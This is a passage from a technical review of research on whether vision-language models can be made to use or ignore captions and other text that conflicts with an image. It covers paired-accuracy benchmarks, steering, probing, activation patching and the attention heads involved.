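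Even then, a correct answer to the first request would show only that the model can identify the caption, not that it did so while writing the description. To test that, researchers could run the prompt with a labelled caption, save the activations for the caption's words, and insert them into a run where the caption has no label and the model is told to ignore it. If "red" then disappeared from the description, the missing label would have caused the failure. Repeating the test with activations from a run with an unrelated label in the same place would show whether the change came from the word "Caption" or from the insertion itself.

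## Whether an instruction can turn the use of text on and off

A model that can tell which input is the caption may still use it when a user asks it not to. A test of this needs two instructions for the same item, one to use the text and one to ignore it, because a model that never used captions would seem to obey every instruction to ignore them. Minder and colleagues designed such a test for text-only models. In their example, a user asks for the main argument of a newspaper opinion article, and the model should rely on the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model should rely more on what it already knows.

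### Both instructions on the same item

Li and colleagues extended the test to images using WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 items. Each item has a picture that contradicts prior knowledge, such as a watermelon with a red rind, and a question whose answer depends on whether one goes by the picture or by prior knowledge.

| Type of question | Items |
|---|---|
| Surroundings and other features of a thing or scene | 1,537 |
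| Relative size | 773 |
| Number of parts or objects | 390 |
| Colour | 282 |
| Relative weight, shown on a balance scale | 67 |

Most of the pictures come from earlier test sets, and the researchers made the rest with an image-editing model. They kept an existing picture only if two people agreed that the question had different answers with and without it.

Each item also has a sentence stating what the picture shows. In the picture version, the prompt contains the picture, the question and either "Consider only the image to answer the question" or "Ignore the image to answer the question". In the statement version, a line such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by the iceberg" replaces the picture, and the instruction refers to the statement. The text then conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, not with an image, so a model that ignores the statement as instructed answers from memory.

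The main measure is paired accuracy, which credits an item only if the model obeys both instructions:

paired accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ Uᵢ · Gᵢ

N is the number of items. Uᵢ is 1 if, under "consider only", the model gives the answer from the picture or statement a higher probability than the answer from prior knowledge, and 0 otherwise. Gᵢ is 1 if, under "ignore", the answer from prior knowledge has the higher probability, and 0 otherwise. The product UᵢGᵢ is 1 only when both are 1. Minder and colleagues used a stricter version that requires the model to write the right answer both times, so "emerald" counts as wrong where the expected answer is "green".

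### Answers that stay the same

Li and colleagues tested six small open models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The table shows their average scores in percent before any extra training.

| | Statement | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it when told to consider only it | 73.9 | 45.7 |
| Uses prior knowledge when told to ignore it | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Both, on the same item | 43.4 | 14.7 |

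With statements, the models followed one instruction on 73.9% of items and the other on 69.5% (the first two rows), but they followed both on only 43.4%. If success under one instruction were unrelated to success under the other, that figure would be about 51% (0.739 × 0.695). Instead, it is the lowest possible given the two separate rates (73.9 + 69.5 − 100 = 43.4%). With pictures, the models followed both instructions on 14.7% of items, and the lowest possible figure is 14.6% (45.7 + 68.9 − 100).

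An overlap this low means that almost no item failed under both instructions, which would require a model to prefer prior knowledge when told to use the statement and the statement when told to ignore it. In nearly every failure, the model preferred the same answer under both instructions. With statements, that answer came from prior knowledge on 26.1% of items (100 − 73.9) and from the statement on 30.5% (100 − 69.5). With pictures, it came from prior knowledge on about 54% and from the picture on about 31%.

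The overlap suggests, by a rough measure, that models were worse at following instructions to use or ignore pictures than statements. They used the picture when told to on 45.7% of items, and the statement on 73.9%. On those items, they also ignored the picture when told to only about a third of the time (14.7/45.7), compared with 59% for the statement (43.4/73.9). Li and colleagues conclude instead that models ignore pictures and statements about equally well, because the second row of the table is nearly the same for both. But most of the 68.9% for pictures comes from items on which the models answered from prior knowledge even when told to use the picture, so they had nothing to switch off.

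The averages also hide large differences between types of question. The researchers give these paired accuracies for four of the five:

| Type of question | Statement | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| Surroundings and other features | 50.0 | 20.8 |
| Number | 60.4 | 2.8 |
| Weight | 29.2 | 0.5 |

A statement can give a number in one word, but a model has to count what is in a picture. The models also failed in different ways on different questions, tending to rely on prior knowledge for number, weight and surroundings, and on the picture for colour and size. Telling them more firmly to use the picture might therefore help when a user asks how many legs the animal in it has, but not when the user asks what colour a watermelon usually is.

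In all three model families, the gap between statements and pictures was wider for the larger model. In Qwen3.5, it grew from 18 percentage points at 4 billion parameters to 56 at 9 billion.

### Missing control and missing information

A model could fail to use a picture because it has not extracted the relevant fact, or because it has extracted the fact but the instruction does not make it use that fact in its answer. Li and colleagues first checked whether the fact was there by training a separate network, on ordinary photographs alone, to redraw a picture from a model's last-layer activations at the image tokens. They then applied the network to pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found that 93% to 98% preserved the wrong number, depending on the model. The models had answered almost none of the questions about these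 pictures correctly.

This shows that the information was still present at the end of the network, but not that it was in a form the model could use when writing its answer. The researchers therefore tried two ways to improve the models' control.

They first fine-tuned the models on 1,136 of the items about surroundings, with both instructions. Average paired accuracy for pictures rose from 14.7% to 52.7%. It approached 80% on colour, which was not in the training set, so the models had learned something more general than how to answer questions about surroundings. Accuracy improved least on number and weight.

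The second method, steering, changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. At a chosen layer, the researchers took the activations h at the last position of the prompt and replaced them with

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

where u is a vector of length 1 and u · h measures how far h points in its direction. The change removes that component and puts a fixed amount c in its place, leaving everything at right angles to u as it was. One value of c steers the model towards the picture and another towards prior knowledge. To find u, they took the fine-tuned models and trained the vector so that swapping this one component between prompts with opposite instructions also swapped the answers. They then used it in the original models, with no instruction in the prompt. Paired accuracy for pictures was 37.7%, more than twice what the written instructions had achieved. A random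 direction in the same place gave 5.9%, so the gain depended on the particular direction.

Because each item ends in one of four ways, the published averages are enough to work out how often each happened:

| | Answer changes as instructed | Prior knowledge both times | Picture or statement both times | Opposite of both instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, untrained | 14.7 | 54.2 | 31.0 | 0.1 |
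| Pictures, steered | 37.7 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| Pictures, fine-tuned | 52.7 | 35.7 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Statements, untrained | 43.4 | 26.1 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Statements, steered | 53.3 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 4.9 |
| Statements, fine-tuned | 86.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 0.1 |

The steered models had the same weights as the original models and saw the same pictures. So on many of the items that steering fixed, the models already had the information they needed for both answers but lacked control over which one to give. The gain from fine-tuning is weaker evidence for this, since training can also teach a model to read pictures better. Steering also pushed about 5% of items the wrong way, which written instructions almost never did.

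Control is only part of the problem. The same kind of fine-tuning brought paired accuracy to 86.3% for statements but only 52.7% for pictures, and the models still answered from prior knowledge on more than a third of the picture items. Many of those items were probably about number and weight, and the models may not have been able to work out the answer from the picture at all. Scores for pictures are lower on the stricter measure (8.2% untrained, 17.9% steered and 35.9% fine-tuned), but the methods rank in the same order.

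The steering method also comes from Minder and colleagues, who got better results with text alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 passages that contradict well-known facts, each with an instruction to use or ignore the passage, and it reached a paired accuracy of 95%. With the instruction removed and a single direction set by hand, it reached 83%. The same direction worked in the version of the model without this training, which reached 73% with no instruction, well above its score with one. Ten worked examples in the prompt also raised that version's accuracy to about 88%. A model can therefore have most of the ability to switch between using and ignoring a text, yet respond poorly to a plain request to do so.

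### Choosing between an image and a caption

Dassen and colleagues showed models an image together with a conflicting statement, which WhatIfVis never does, and told them which of the two to use. They then changed one source at a time. For example, if the image shows a purple frog, the caption calls it green and the model is told to use the image, it should answer "purple". The answer should change to "orange" if the frog in the image is made orange, but stay "purple" if only the caption changes. The table gives averages for three small open models on four sets of items, as percentages of all items.

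| Request | Correct at first | Also correct after the requested source changed | Also correct after the other source changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the image | 55.5 | 36.7 | 45.5 |
| Use the text | 84.8 | 78.4 | 79.9 |

The last column comes closest in these studies to testing whether a model can ignore a caption and use the image. When the models were told to use the image, changing only the caption made about 18% of their initially correct answers wrong, compared with about 6% when they were told to use the text and the image was changed. The instruction therefore worked much better for getting models to use the text than for getting them to ignore it.

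Dassen and colleagues also found that they could easily add much of the missing control. They gave each model two new vocabulary words, one for using the image and one for using the text, and trained only the vectors that represent those words. The word for the image raised the three figures in the first row to 80.0%, 66.4% and 73.3%. The models could not reliably explain what the new words meant. When asked which source each word referred to, Gemma 3 4B was right only half the time, no better than guessing.

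On frames from news videos, the models were again limited by the information they could get from the image. The learned word for the image directed the model there for its answer, but the model still had to find a small detail in a busy scene. When the researchers cropped the frames around that detail, without retraining the models, Qwen3.5-4B's answer with the learned word correctly followed a change of frame in 48.6% of cases, up from 20.2% with the full frame.

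### Telling a model that a source may be irrelevant

Users often don't know whether a source will help, so they may add a warning instead of a firm instruction. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning about images. Models rated words either for how concrete they are, from 1 to 5, or for how easily they bring a picture to mind, from 1 to 7. They saw each word with a photograph found by an image search for that word. The rating is supposed to concern the word in general, so the photograph should not affect it.

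Adding a photograph usually raised the ratings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already rated hard-to-picture words 1.5 points too high without an image, and a photograph increased the error to 2.2 points. Its ratings of concrete words were too low, so the photograph made those more accurate. On a sample of 500 words, replacing a blank image with a photograph also raised human ratings, but by 0.39 points, compared with 1.02 for the model.

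The researchers then added a sentence saying that the image might be irrelevant and asking for a rating based only on the word, and compared it with four other wordings. The table shows the percentage of words for which each wording moved Qwen2.5-VL's rating closer to the human one, minus the percentage for which it moved the rating further away, excluding ties.

| Added sentence, in brief | Abstract words | Concrete words | Hard to picture | Easy to picture |
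|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image may be irrelevant, so use only the word | +44 | −64 | +70 | +12 |
| Ignore visual details unrelated to the word | +23 | −62 | −1 | +2 |
| Use the image only if it helps | +19 | −46 | +1 | −9 |
| Don't let irrelevant image content affect the rating | +22 | −50 | −39 | −16 |
| If image and word don't match, put the word first | +84 | −81 | +72 | +16 |

The first sentence seems to have partly undone the photograph's effect. It made ratings more accurate where the photograph had pushed them too high, and less accurate where the photograph had corrected ratings that were too low. An instruction to ignore an image should do both if it works, even though the ratings of concrete words got worse.

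The effect of wording is harder to explain. On hard-to-picture words, five instructions with nearly the same purpose had effects ranging from a large benefit to a clear loss. The two that worked told the model which source to prioritise. Two of the other three left the model to decide which parts of the image were irrelevant or helpful, and a model that handles irrelevant images poorly may also be poor at recognising them. This explanation is only a guess based on five instructions and one model.

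By contrast, the warning about captions that Zhou and colleagues tried did not help. The captions in their dataset, MoGround, are true but don't answer the question. In one item, the caption describes a painting of the abduction of Helen of Troy, and the question is about the colour of a flag on a ship's mast, which only the painting shows. To check that the captions didn't give away the answers, the researchers had another model answer each question from the image alone, the caption alone and both together. They kept a question about the image only if that model was right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. Across both kinds of question, this filtering removed about three quarters of the candidates.

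Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of correct answers that the caption overturned from 7.6% to 12.0% on the main test and from 27.4% to 31.8% on the harder one. Some of the captions' effect had little to do with what they said. Across the full main set, the real caption overturned an average of 7.8% of correct answers, a caption from a different image 5.8%, the same caption with its words shuffled 5.6%, and empty filler of the same length 3.6%. Text that made no claims thus produced almost half of the effect, and an instruction to disregard a caption's claims may not reduce that part.

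Irrelevant images could also make models answer questions about a text incorrectly. On a harder set that included exam-level reading passages, four of the seven models lost more correct answers with an irrelevant image than with an irrelevant caption. Two lost more with the caption, and one showed no clear difference. Models were generally easier to distract from whichever source, image or text, they used less well when it was given alone.

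Fine-tuning again helped where the instruction had not. Zhou and colleagues trained the models on about 2,000 items, sometimes leaving out the caption and sometimes replacing it with a misleading one. This cut the loss of correct answers by 51% on the main test, 47% on the harder one and 29% on the set with reading passages, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.1 points. They did not test the warning on the two leading proprietary models in their study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which lost 9.1% and 11.7% of their correct answers to captions on the harder test.

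### Why the same text counts under one prompt and not another

These results make more sense if an instruction shifts the balance between two answers instead of selecting one outright. Suppose that "consider only the statement" multiplies the odds of the statement's answer over the answer from prior knowledge by five, and "ignore the statement" divides them by five. If the odds start at 3 to 1, they become 15 to 1 under the first instruction and 3 to 5 under the second, and the model follows both. If they start at 20 to 1, they become 100 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the model gives the statement's answer both times. If they start at 1 to 20, the model gives the answer from prior knowledge both times.

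Such a shift would add one more term to the sum in the formula that Barua and colleagues fitted to conflicting images and texts. Li and colleagues did not measure such shifts, and the factor of five is a made-up example. But the idea explains why almost no item failed under both instructions. A model cannot fail an item under both as long as "consider only" shifts the model toward the statement at least as much as "ignore" does.

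The size of the shift depends on the wording of the prompt. Some of Jiang and colleagues' sentences produced a large shift, while Deng and colleagues' requests to focus on the image produced a small one. The model's familiarity with the wording may also matter. Minder and colleagues gave their instruction both in words and as a number, with "Context weight: 0" telling the model to ignore the passage. A model trained on the numbers could follow the instruction in words, but a model trained on the words had trouble with the numbers.

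Whether a model initially favours the picture or the text depends partly on the task. A model can read a colour directly from a picture, so it has a good chance of giving the picture's answer. It is much less likely to do so when asked about an unusual number of legs, which takes careful counting. A sentence that states the number removes the need to count.

Confidence in the competing answer matters in the same way. Before adding a caption, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the model's score for the right option was ahead of its score for the best wrong one. The smaller this lead, the more likely the caption was to overturn the answer. Given one answer that the caption later overturned and one that survived it, the lead was smaller for the overturned one 87% of the time on the main test. Across models and kinds of image, the researchers found that

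share of correct answers lost ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy without the added source

with both in percent. The formula predicts that a model with 90% accuracy loses about 4% of its correct answers to an unneeded source and one with 50% accuracy about 14%. When the researchers shrank the images to make them harder to read, the same models lost more answers to the same captions, so the relation is not only a difference between good and bad models.

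Such a competing answer can come from what the model learned in training. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studied prompts that contradict this knowledge. The models tended to accept the new information when the prompt named its subject in words, but to answer from memory when the subject appeared in an image. The researchers propose that a model takes longer to work out what an image shows, and by then it has already begun to recall the usual fact. Step-by-step reasoning did not seem to remove the difference.

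For the bench photograph, this suggests that the instruction "ignore the caption" will matter most when the umbrella is neither perfectly clear nor very hard to see. A good model will probably write "green" with or without the instruction if the umbrella is large and plainly green, but it may write "red" despite the instruction if the umbrella is a few dark pixels. For the women's names, neither the photograph nor prior knowledge offers a competing answer. All of these tests score competing answers, so they don't show whether the same instruction would keep the names out of a description.

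## Whether text changes what is seen or only what is answered

Suppose a model describes the bench photograph and writes that Joan Pell holds a red umbrella, which matches the caption, but the umbrella in the picture is green. The caption may have changed how the model read the image, so that it no longer registered the umbrella as green. Or the model may have registered the green umbrella but still used the caption's "red" in its answer.

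The two explanations call for different remedies. If the text changes what the model sees, the model should describe the image before it receives the text. If the text changes only the answer, a clearer instruction may be enough, and hiding the caption would remove the women's names for little benefit. A model may also be unable to make out the colour and take it from the caption instead, so a test of the two explanations needs details that the model reports correctly without text.

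### Describing the image before reading the text

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) varied when a model receives the text. Half of their 998 cases use ordinary photographs, and half use AI-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as ice cream in a microwave. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a reference answer and several accompanying texts for each picture. For the unusual pictures, the false text describes the ordinary scene one would expect.

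Their main method uses two calls to the same model. In the first, the model gets the image and the question but not the text, and writes a report with a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the second, it gets the question, the text and the report, but not the image. Its instructions in the second call are to trust the report over the text if the confidence is above 0.7, and that it may fall back on the text if the confidence is below 0.4 or the report states that the evidence isn't visible.

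The table gives percentage accuracy on the unusual pictures. The model gets no text in the first two columns and false text in the others. For the second column, the researchers scored the first call's report as if it were the answer.

| Model | Image only | Report alone | Image and text | Stronger wording | Two calls, text in both | Two calls, text only in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 49.7 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
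| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 54.9 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7 | 35.9 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 39.7 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2 | 48.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

Adding false text cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 7.9%, despite an instruction to prioritise the image in a conflict. A more strongly worded instruction raised accuracy to 50.5% with the same images and text in a single call, so the text had not made the additional images it got right unreadable. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5% when instructed to list the visual evidence, list the text's claims, state whether they conflicted, and then answer. That closes 86% of the gap between 7.9% and 84.2% with the text present throughout, which favours the explanation that text changes only what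 is answered. This isn't conclusive, because listing the visual evidence may also make the model read the image more carefully.

The last two columns give the most direct test of the first explanation, since both methods use two calls and differ mainly in whether the first call includes the text. Withholding the text raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by 3.5 to 8.2 points, and lowered Kimi K2.5's by 5.2 points. But the prompts for the first call also differ. The prompt with the text encourages the model to use it to identify objects, which may account for part of GPT-5.1's gap. And because the model writes the report, the text could affect the wording without affecting how the model read the image.

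Adding the second call raised GPT-5.1's score by 34.5 points over the report alone, although that call has no image and the text supports a wrong answer. Most of the correct answers must have come from information in the reports. In one case, Kimi K2.5's report mentioned the electric guitar that an ancient warrior was holding, but also the spears and shields one would expect. The second call picked out the guitar. The score for the report alone therefore understates what the model detected in the image.

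A second call doesn't help much without a rule for weighing the two sources. In another version, GPT-5.1 received a visual description and the false text in the second call, and the only instruction for handling conflicts was to use its best judgement. It scored 11.8%.

### Questions about what is usual

GPT-5.1's low score with the image alone is a problem for the whole comparison. The microwave question is "What food is usually heated in a microwave?" "Leftovers" is a sensible answer whatever the picture shows, but it counts as wrong. Lai and Huang take the low scores to confirm that the pictures conflict with common sense, but the models may also have answered the question literally. The models that Vankadaru and DuTell tested on pictures from the same collection preferred the image's answer in at least 64% of conflicts. Their test scored two given answers instead of free responses, but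 the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference.

The results with true text support this reading. Five of the six models did worse with true text than with false text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 29.3% with true text and 52.3% with false. We would expect the opposite if the models simply took their answers from the text. A likely reason is that the models were told to prioritise the image if it conflicted with the text. This instruction applies when the text is false, but when the text is true the model is free to say what is usual.

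The same instruction may explain why five models scored higher with false text than with the image alone, since the image-only prompt doesn't include it. Lai and Huang suggest instead that text can help some models interpret an unusual picture. True text did raise the scores of three of the models, by 2.2 to 20.7 points, which may support this explanation. Both the stronger wording and the second call also include an instruction to answer about this particular image, so some of their benefit comes from making the question clearer rather than from changing when the model reads the text.

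When given image and text together, GPT-5.1 gave answers that matched the false text in 92.0% of the unusual cases. In these cases the false text supports the same answer as prior knowledge, so a match doesn't show which of them the answer came from. The ordinary photographs give a cleaner measure, because there the false text contradicts both the image and common sense. GPT-5.1's accuracy on them fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with false text, a real drop but a much smaller one than the 7.9% figure suggests.

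The grading is a smaller concern. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and its scores matched human labels for 99.5% of 200 answers that GPT-5.1 gave to unusual cases with false text. One author also reviewed 719 of its decisions across models and conditions and accepted 718. But these checks assumed that Gemini's reference answers were correct, and they did not separately cover the scores for the report alone.

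### The strength and authorship of the false text

False text did not always lower GPT-5.1's score. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote weaker versions, such as "A woman is holding a bunch of balloons" and the even weaker "The scene resembles a woman holding balloons". GPT-5.1 scored 48.3% with the first kind and 39.1% with the second, both above its 26.3% with no text. The original texts, which did lower its score, were longer and described the image more assertively. Suggesting a wrong answer was therefore not enough to lower the score, but the versions differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

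Results also depended on who wrote the text. When GPT-4o wrote new false texts for 100 of the unusual pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with image and text together. Stronger wording raised this to 84.0%, and the two-call method, which withholds the text from the first call, raised it to 85.0%. The two-call method therefore beat stronger wording by only one point, compared with 34 points on the full set. Three other models did better with image and text together than with the two-call method.

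The new texts probably don't account for the whole rise from 7.9% to 68.0%. The score for the report alone also rose, from 49.7% to 61.0%, even though the model writes the report without seeing the text. The smaller set must therefore have had easier pictures or questions. Even so, GPT-5.1's sharp drop is better evidence about one set of questions and texts than about how the model handles false captions in general.

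### Correct information behind a wrong answer

Other researchers have looked inside models for information missing from their wrong answers. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The pictures had no accompanying text, so a model that answered "yellow" was relying on prior knowledge.

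The researchers compared each model's activations for the blue banana with those for an ordinary yellow one. The average difference for correct answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the difference for wrong ones, depending on the model. It should have been consistently larger for correct answers if the models had failed to register the colour when they answered "yellow". Probes could also identify the colour almost perfectly by the middle of the network, with nearly the same confidence whether the final answer was right or wrong.

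They then inserted the activations from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. This changed between 60% and 84% of the answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text tokens had almost none, so the answers depended on information in the image tokens. But the swap only replaced the unusual colour with the usual one, so it doesn't show that a model could have used the image information when it answered wrongly.

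Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often errors have this form. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs, and used a probe to check whether the image tokens contained evidence for the right answer. Because a probe can make mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors for which the evidence is present, and a the share in which the probe finds none. Let b be the share in which it finds none after the researchers make the object harder to see, for example by blurring it. They assume that when the evidence really is absent, the probe finds none at least as often as b. Then

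a ≥ (1 − μ) · b, so μ ≥ 1 − a/b

If, for example, the probe found no evidence in 16% of errors before blurring and in 70% of them after, then the evidence was present in at least 77% of the errors. The estimated share of errors with the evidence present was 84.4% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, with a lower bound of 77.5%, and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a lower bound of 61.0%.

Harder details may give lower figures. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used probes to look for the correct count when Qwen models had answered with the familiar one instead. It found strong evidence of the correct count in 49.8% of these errors for a model with 3 billion parameters and 62.5% for one with 7 billion. Redrawing pictures from a model's last layer preserved unusual numbers of legs far more often, but the model has not necessarily counted the legs just because people can count them in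 the drawing.

Information that a probe can read may also play no part in the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, asked three models whether an object was in a picture, and found that their middle layers favoured the correct answer in 68% to 91% of errors. But these layers favoured the correct answer in at least 95% of cases where the model wrongly answered "no" and fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes", so they may have favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed. Zhang also inserted activations from other questions and corrected almost no errors, but this was a weak test because those questions had the opposite correct answer.

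Together, these studies make the second explanation plausible, since a model can register a colour and still answer with a different one. But none of them used a false caption, which could affect a model differently from prior knowledge.

### Whether a caption can change the image tokens

In the most literal form of the first explanation, the caption changes the image tokens. Veikherman and colleagues note that in most current models, only text before the image can do this. A caption placed after the image must therefore have its effect elsewhere.

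The effect of order suggests that false text does little of its damage by changing the image tokens. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, Idefics3-8B answered 97.5% of questions about one set of photographs correctly from the image alone, 66.9% with false text after the image, and 95.0% with false text before it. The text could alter the image tokens only when it came before the image, and in that position it lowered accuracy by just 2.5 points. The other two models also did better with the text first, but false text still lowered their accuracy by 14 and 21 points. Altered image tokens could have contributed to those losses.

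Text placed before an image changes the image tokens to some extent. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared the image tokens for 797 photographs in Gemma 4 12B when the photographs came with no caption, a matching caption or captions from other photographs. The tokens were nearly identical in all three conditions for the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, then diverged quickly. In a second model, Inkling-Small, they changed only slightly. The comparison measured how much the tokens changed, but not whether they moved towards what the caption described.

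In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a request followed by a picture of coloured shapes, and measured how the request changed the image tokens. To measure how strongly the tokens represented "red", for example, they subtracted the average token for all objects from the average for red objects, then checked how far other tokens pointed in that direction. Asking the model to focus on colour or shape strengthened its representation of that property for the objects in the picture. A request that picked out one object strengthened the representation of that object's colour and shape, but barely changed the representation of colours and shapes missing from the picture.

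These changes affected the answers. When the researchers froze the relevant object's tokens to prevent further changes, the model's preference for the right answer weakened. So text can emphasise what is in a picture, but there is no sign here that it adds things that are absent. However, none of the requests made false claims about the objects. Song and colleagues did not test whether a caption that calls a green umbrella red might add some red to the umbrella's tokens.

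A caption could also change what the model reads from the image without changing the image tokens, by affecting what information later tokens take from them. For example, later tokens could get the presence of an umbrella from the image tokens but its colour from the caption. The image tokens would still encode that the umbrella is green, but that information would not reach the point where the model chooses its answer.

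### Reporting something as seen

Asking the model what it saw doesn't settle the question. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Did I See It or Think It?* by adding a pattern for a concept, such as a dog, directly to a model's activations. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" separate from the image, then asked what it saw, whether it had detected a thought, and what the thought was.

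Researchers injected a concept into Gemma 3 27B only at the positions where the model starts and writes its answer, which left the image tokens unchanged. When shown a plain grey image, the model correctly reported the concept as a thought, and not as something seen, in 34.7% of trials. In 22.7% it reported the concept as the main object in the image, and a stronger injection raised this to 51%. A model can therefore report seeing something without any change in how it represents the image. When the prompt lacked the sentence separating thoughts from the image, the share of trials in which the model reported seeing the concept rose from 23% to 65%.

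The researchers also asked for ordinary captions of 108 photographs, using prompts that did not mention thoughts. When they added a visual pattern for an absent object to the image tokens, 87% of the captions mentioned that object. But when asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the model answered yes in at most 19% of cases, compared with 7% without an added pattern. An unrelated pattern had a similar effect on these answers. So if a model writes "red umbrella" in a description and later answers that the umbrella is not red, the later answer is weak evidence that it had identified the colour correctly when writing the description.

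Injecting a concept is artificial, and a caption may not affect activations in the same way. But models also misreport what they have registered when nothing is injected. Hong and Quan had people review answers that models had made up about blank images, even though the models had registered that the images were blank. In 80% of these answers, the reviewers found no sign that anything was missing.

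### Separating the two explanations

A better version of the two-call test would ask a plain question, such as "What colour is the umbrella in this photograph?", and use only photographs for which the model answers correctly without text. The first call would use the same prompt with and without the caption, and that prompt would not encourage the model to use the caption. For example, the umbrella might be green and the caption might call it red. If the model reported "green" in the first call equally often with and without the caption, but still answered "red" at the end, the caption would have changed the answer after the model had read the image. If the caption made the model report "red" in the first call, it could have changed what the model saw or only what it reported.

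With open models, researchers could test whether a false caption changes the image tokens. They would put the caption before the photograph, so that it could affect those tokens, and use a probe trained on photographs without captions to read the umbrella's colour from them. They could then replace the image tokens' activations with those saved from a run with an unrelated caption of the same length. If the description changed from "red" to "green", the false caption had worked by changing the image tokens. If it stayed "red", the cause would lie elsewhere, and the researchers would have to trace both colours through the tokens that follow the image.

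## Which parts of the network carry text into the description

If a model copies "red" from the caption into its description, information about that word must reach the position where the model chooses the colour. Attention heads carry it there, and researchers have looked for which heads are responsible. They usually alter a head's output while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

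### Neither answer is lost

Hua and colleagues did this in 2025, a year before their work on source monitoring. They first checked whether the models had lost one of the competing answers during processing. They paired pictures from five datasets with wrong captions. Four of the datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC) show objects and animals, so a picture of a dog might come with the caption "A photo of a cat". The fifth, CUB-Color, shows birds, and its captions name the wrong colour. The researchers asked the models either what the image showed or what the caption said, and gave them a list of answers that included both.

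The four models, each with 7 billion parameters, almost always did worse with both sources than with one, and most of their errors were answers taken from the source they weren't asked about. They favoured different sources. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported the image when asked about the caption, while LLaVA-1.5 tended to report the caption when asked about the image on ImageNet100 and CUB-Color. Qwen2.5-VL reported the image correctly 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and this low resolution may be why the model so often gave the caption's answer instead.

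On Pascal VOC, probes could read both the image's label and the caption's label from the activations after the early layers, whichever source the question named. Another probe distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly by the last layers. The evidence that the models register the mismatch is slightly weaker than the evidence that they keep both labels, because the mismatch probe did well on pairs in which both labels were new to it but very poorly in the early layers when only one was new, at first classifying all of these mismatched pairs as matching.

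The researchers then asked which source dominated the activations. They had an algorithm sort the activations into groups by similarity, with as many groups as there were labels, and compared the groups with the labels using a score called the V-measure:

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Here h is high if each group contains only one label, and c is high if all items with a given label fall into the same group. If the groups score 0.7 against the image labels and 0.2 against the caption labels, the image dominates by 0.5. Across all combinations of model, collection and question, this gap in the last layer correlated at 0.94 with how often the model reported the requested source.

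The correlation is not very surprising, because a model computes its next word from its last-layer activations, so cases that lead to the same answer should have similar activations there. A comparison within Qwen2.5-VL is more informative. On Pascal VOC, its activations grouped by image label when the question was about the image and by caption label when it was about the caption. On CIFAR-100, they grouped by caption label for both kinds of question.

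### Router heads and promotion heads

Hua and colleagues looked for heads that affect this choice by multiplying the output of one head at a time, at the last position of the prompt, by a number between −10 and 10. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative number reverses it. This method requires no training, unlike the steering direction that Li and colleagues learned. Hua and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on 100 conflict pairs from Pascal VOC, asking it about both the image and the caption in each pair.

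Strengthening a router head makes the model report the source named in the question more often, and weakening it makes the choice between sources close to random. Strengthening a promotion head makes the model report one particular source more often, whatever the question. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy, in percent, when the researchers multiplied the output of one head of each kind by 10. They had chosen all three heads on Pascal VOC.

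| Question about | Collection | Unchanged | Router head | Image promotion head | Caption promotion head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Image | CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| Image | CIFAR-100 | 31.4 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 24.5 |
| Image | ImageNet100 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| Image | CUB-Color | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
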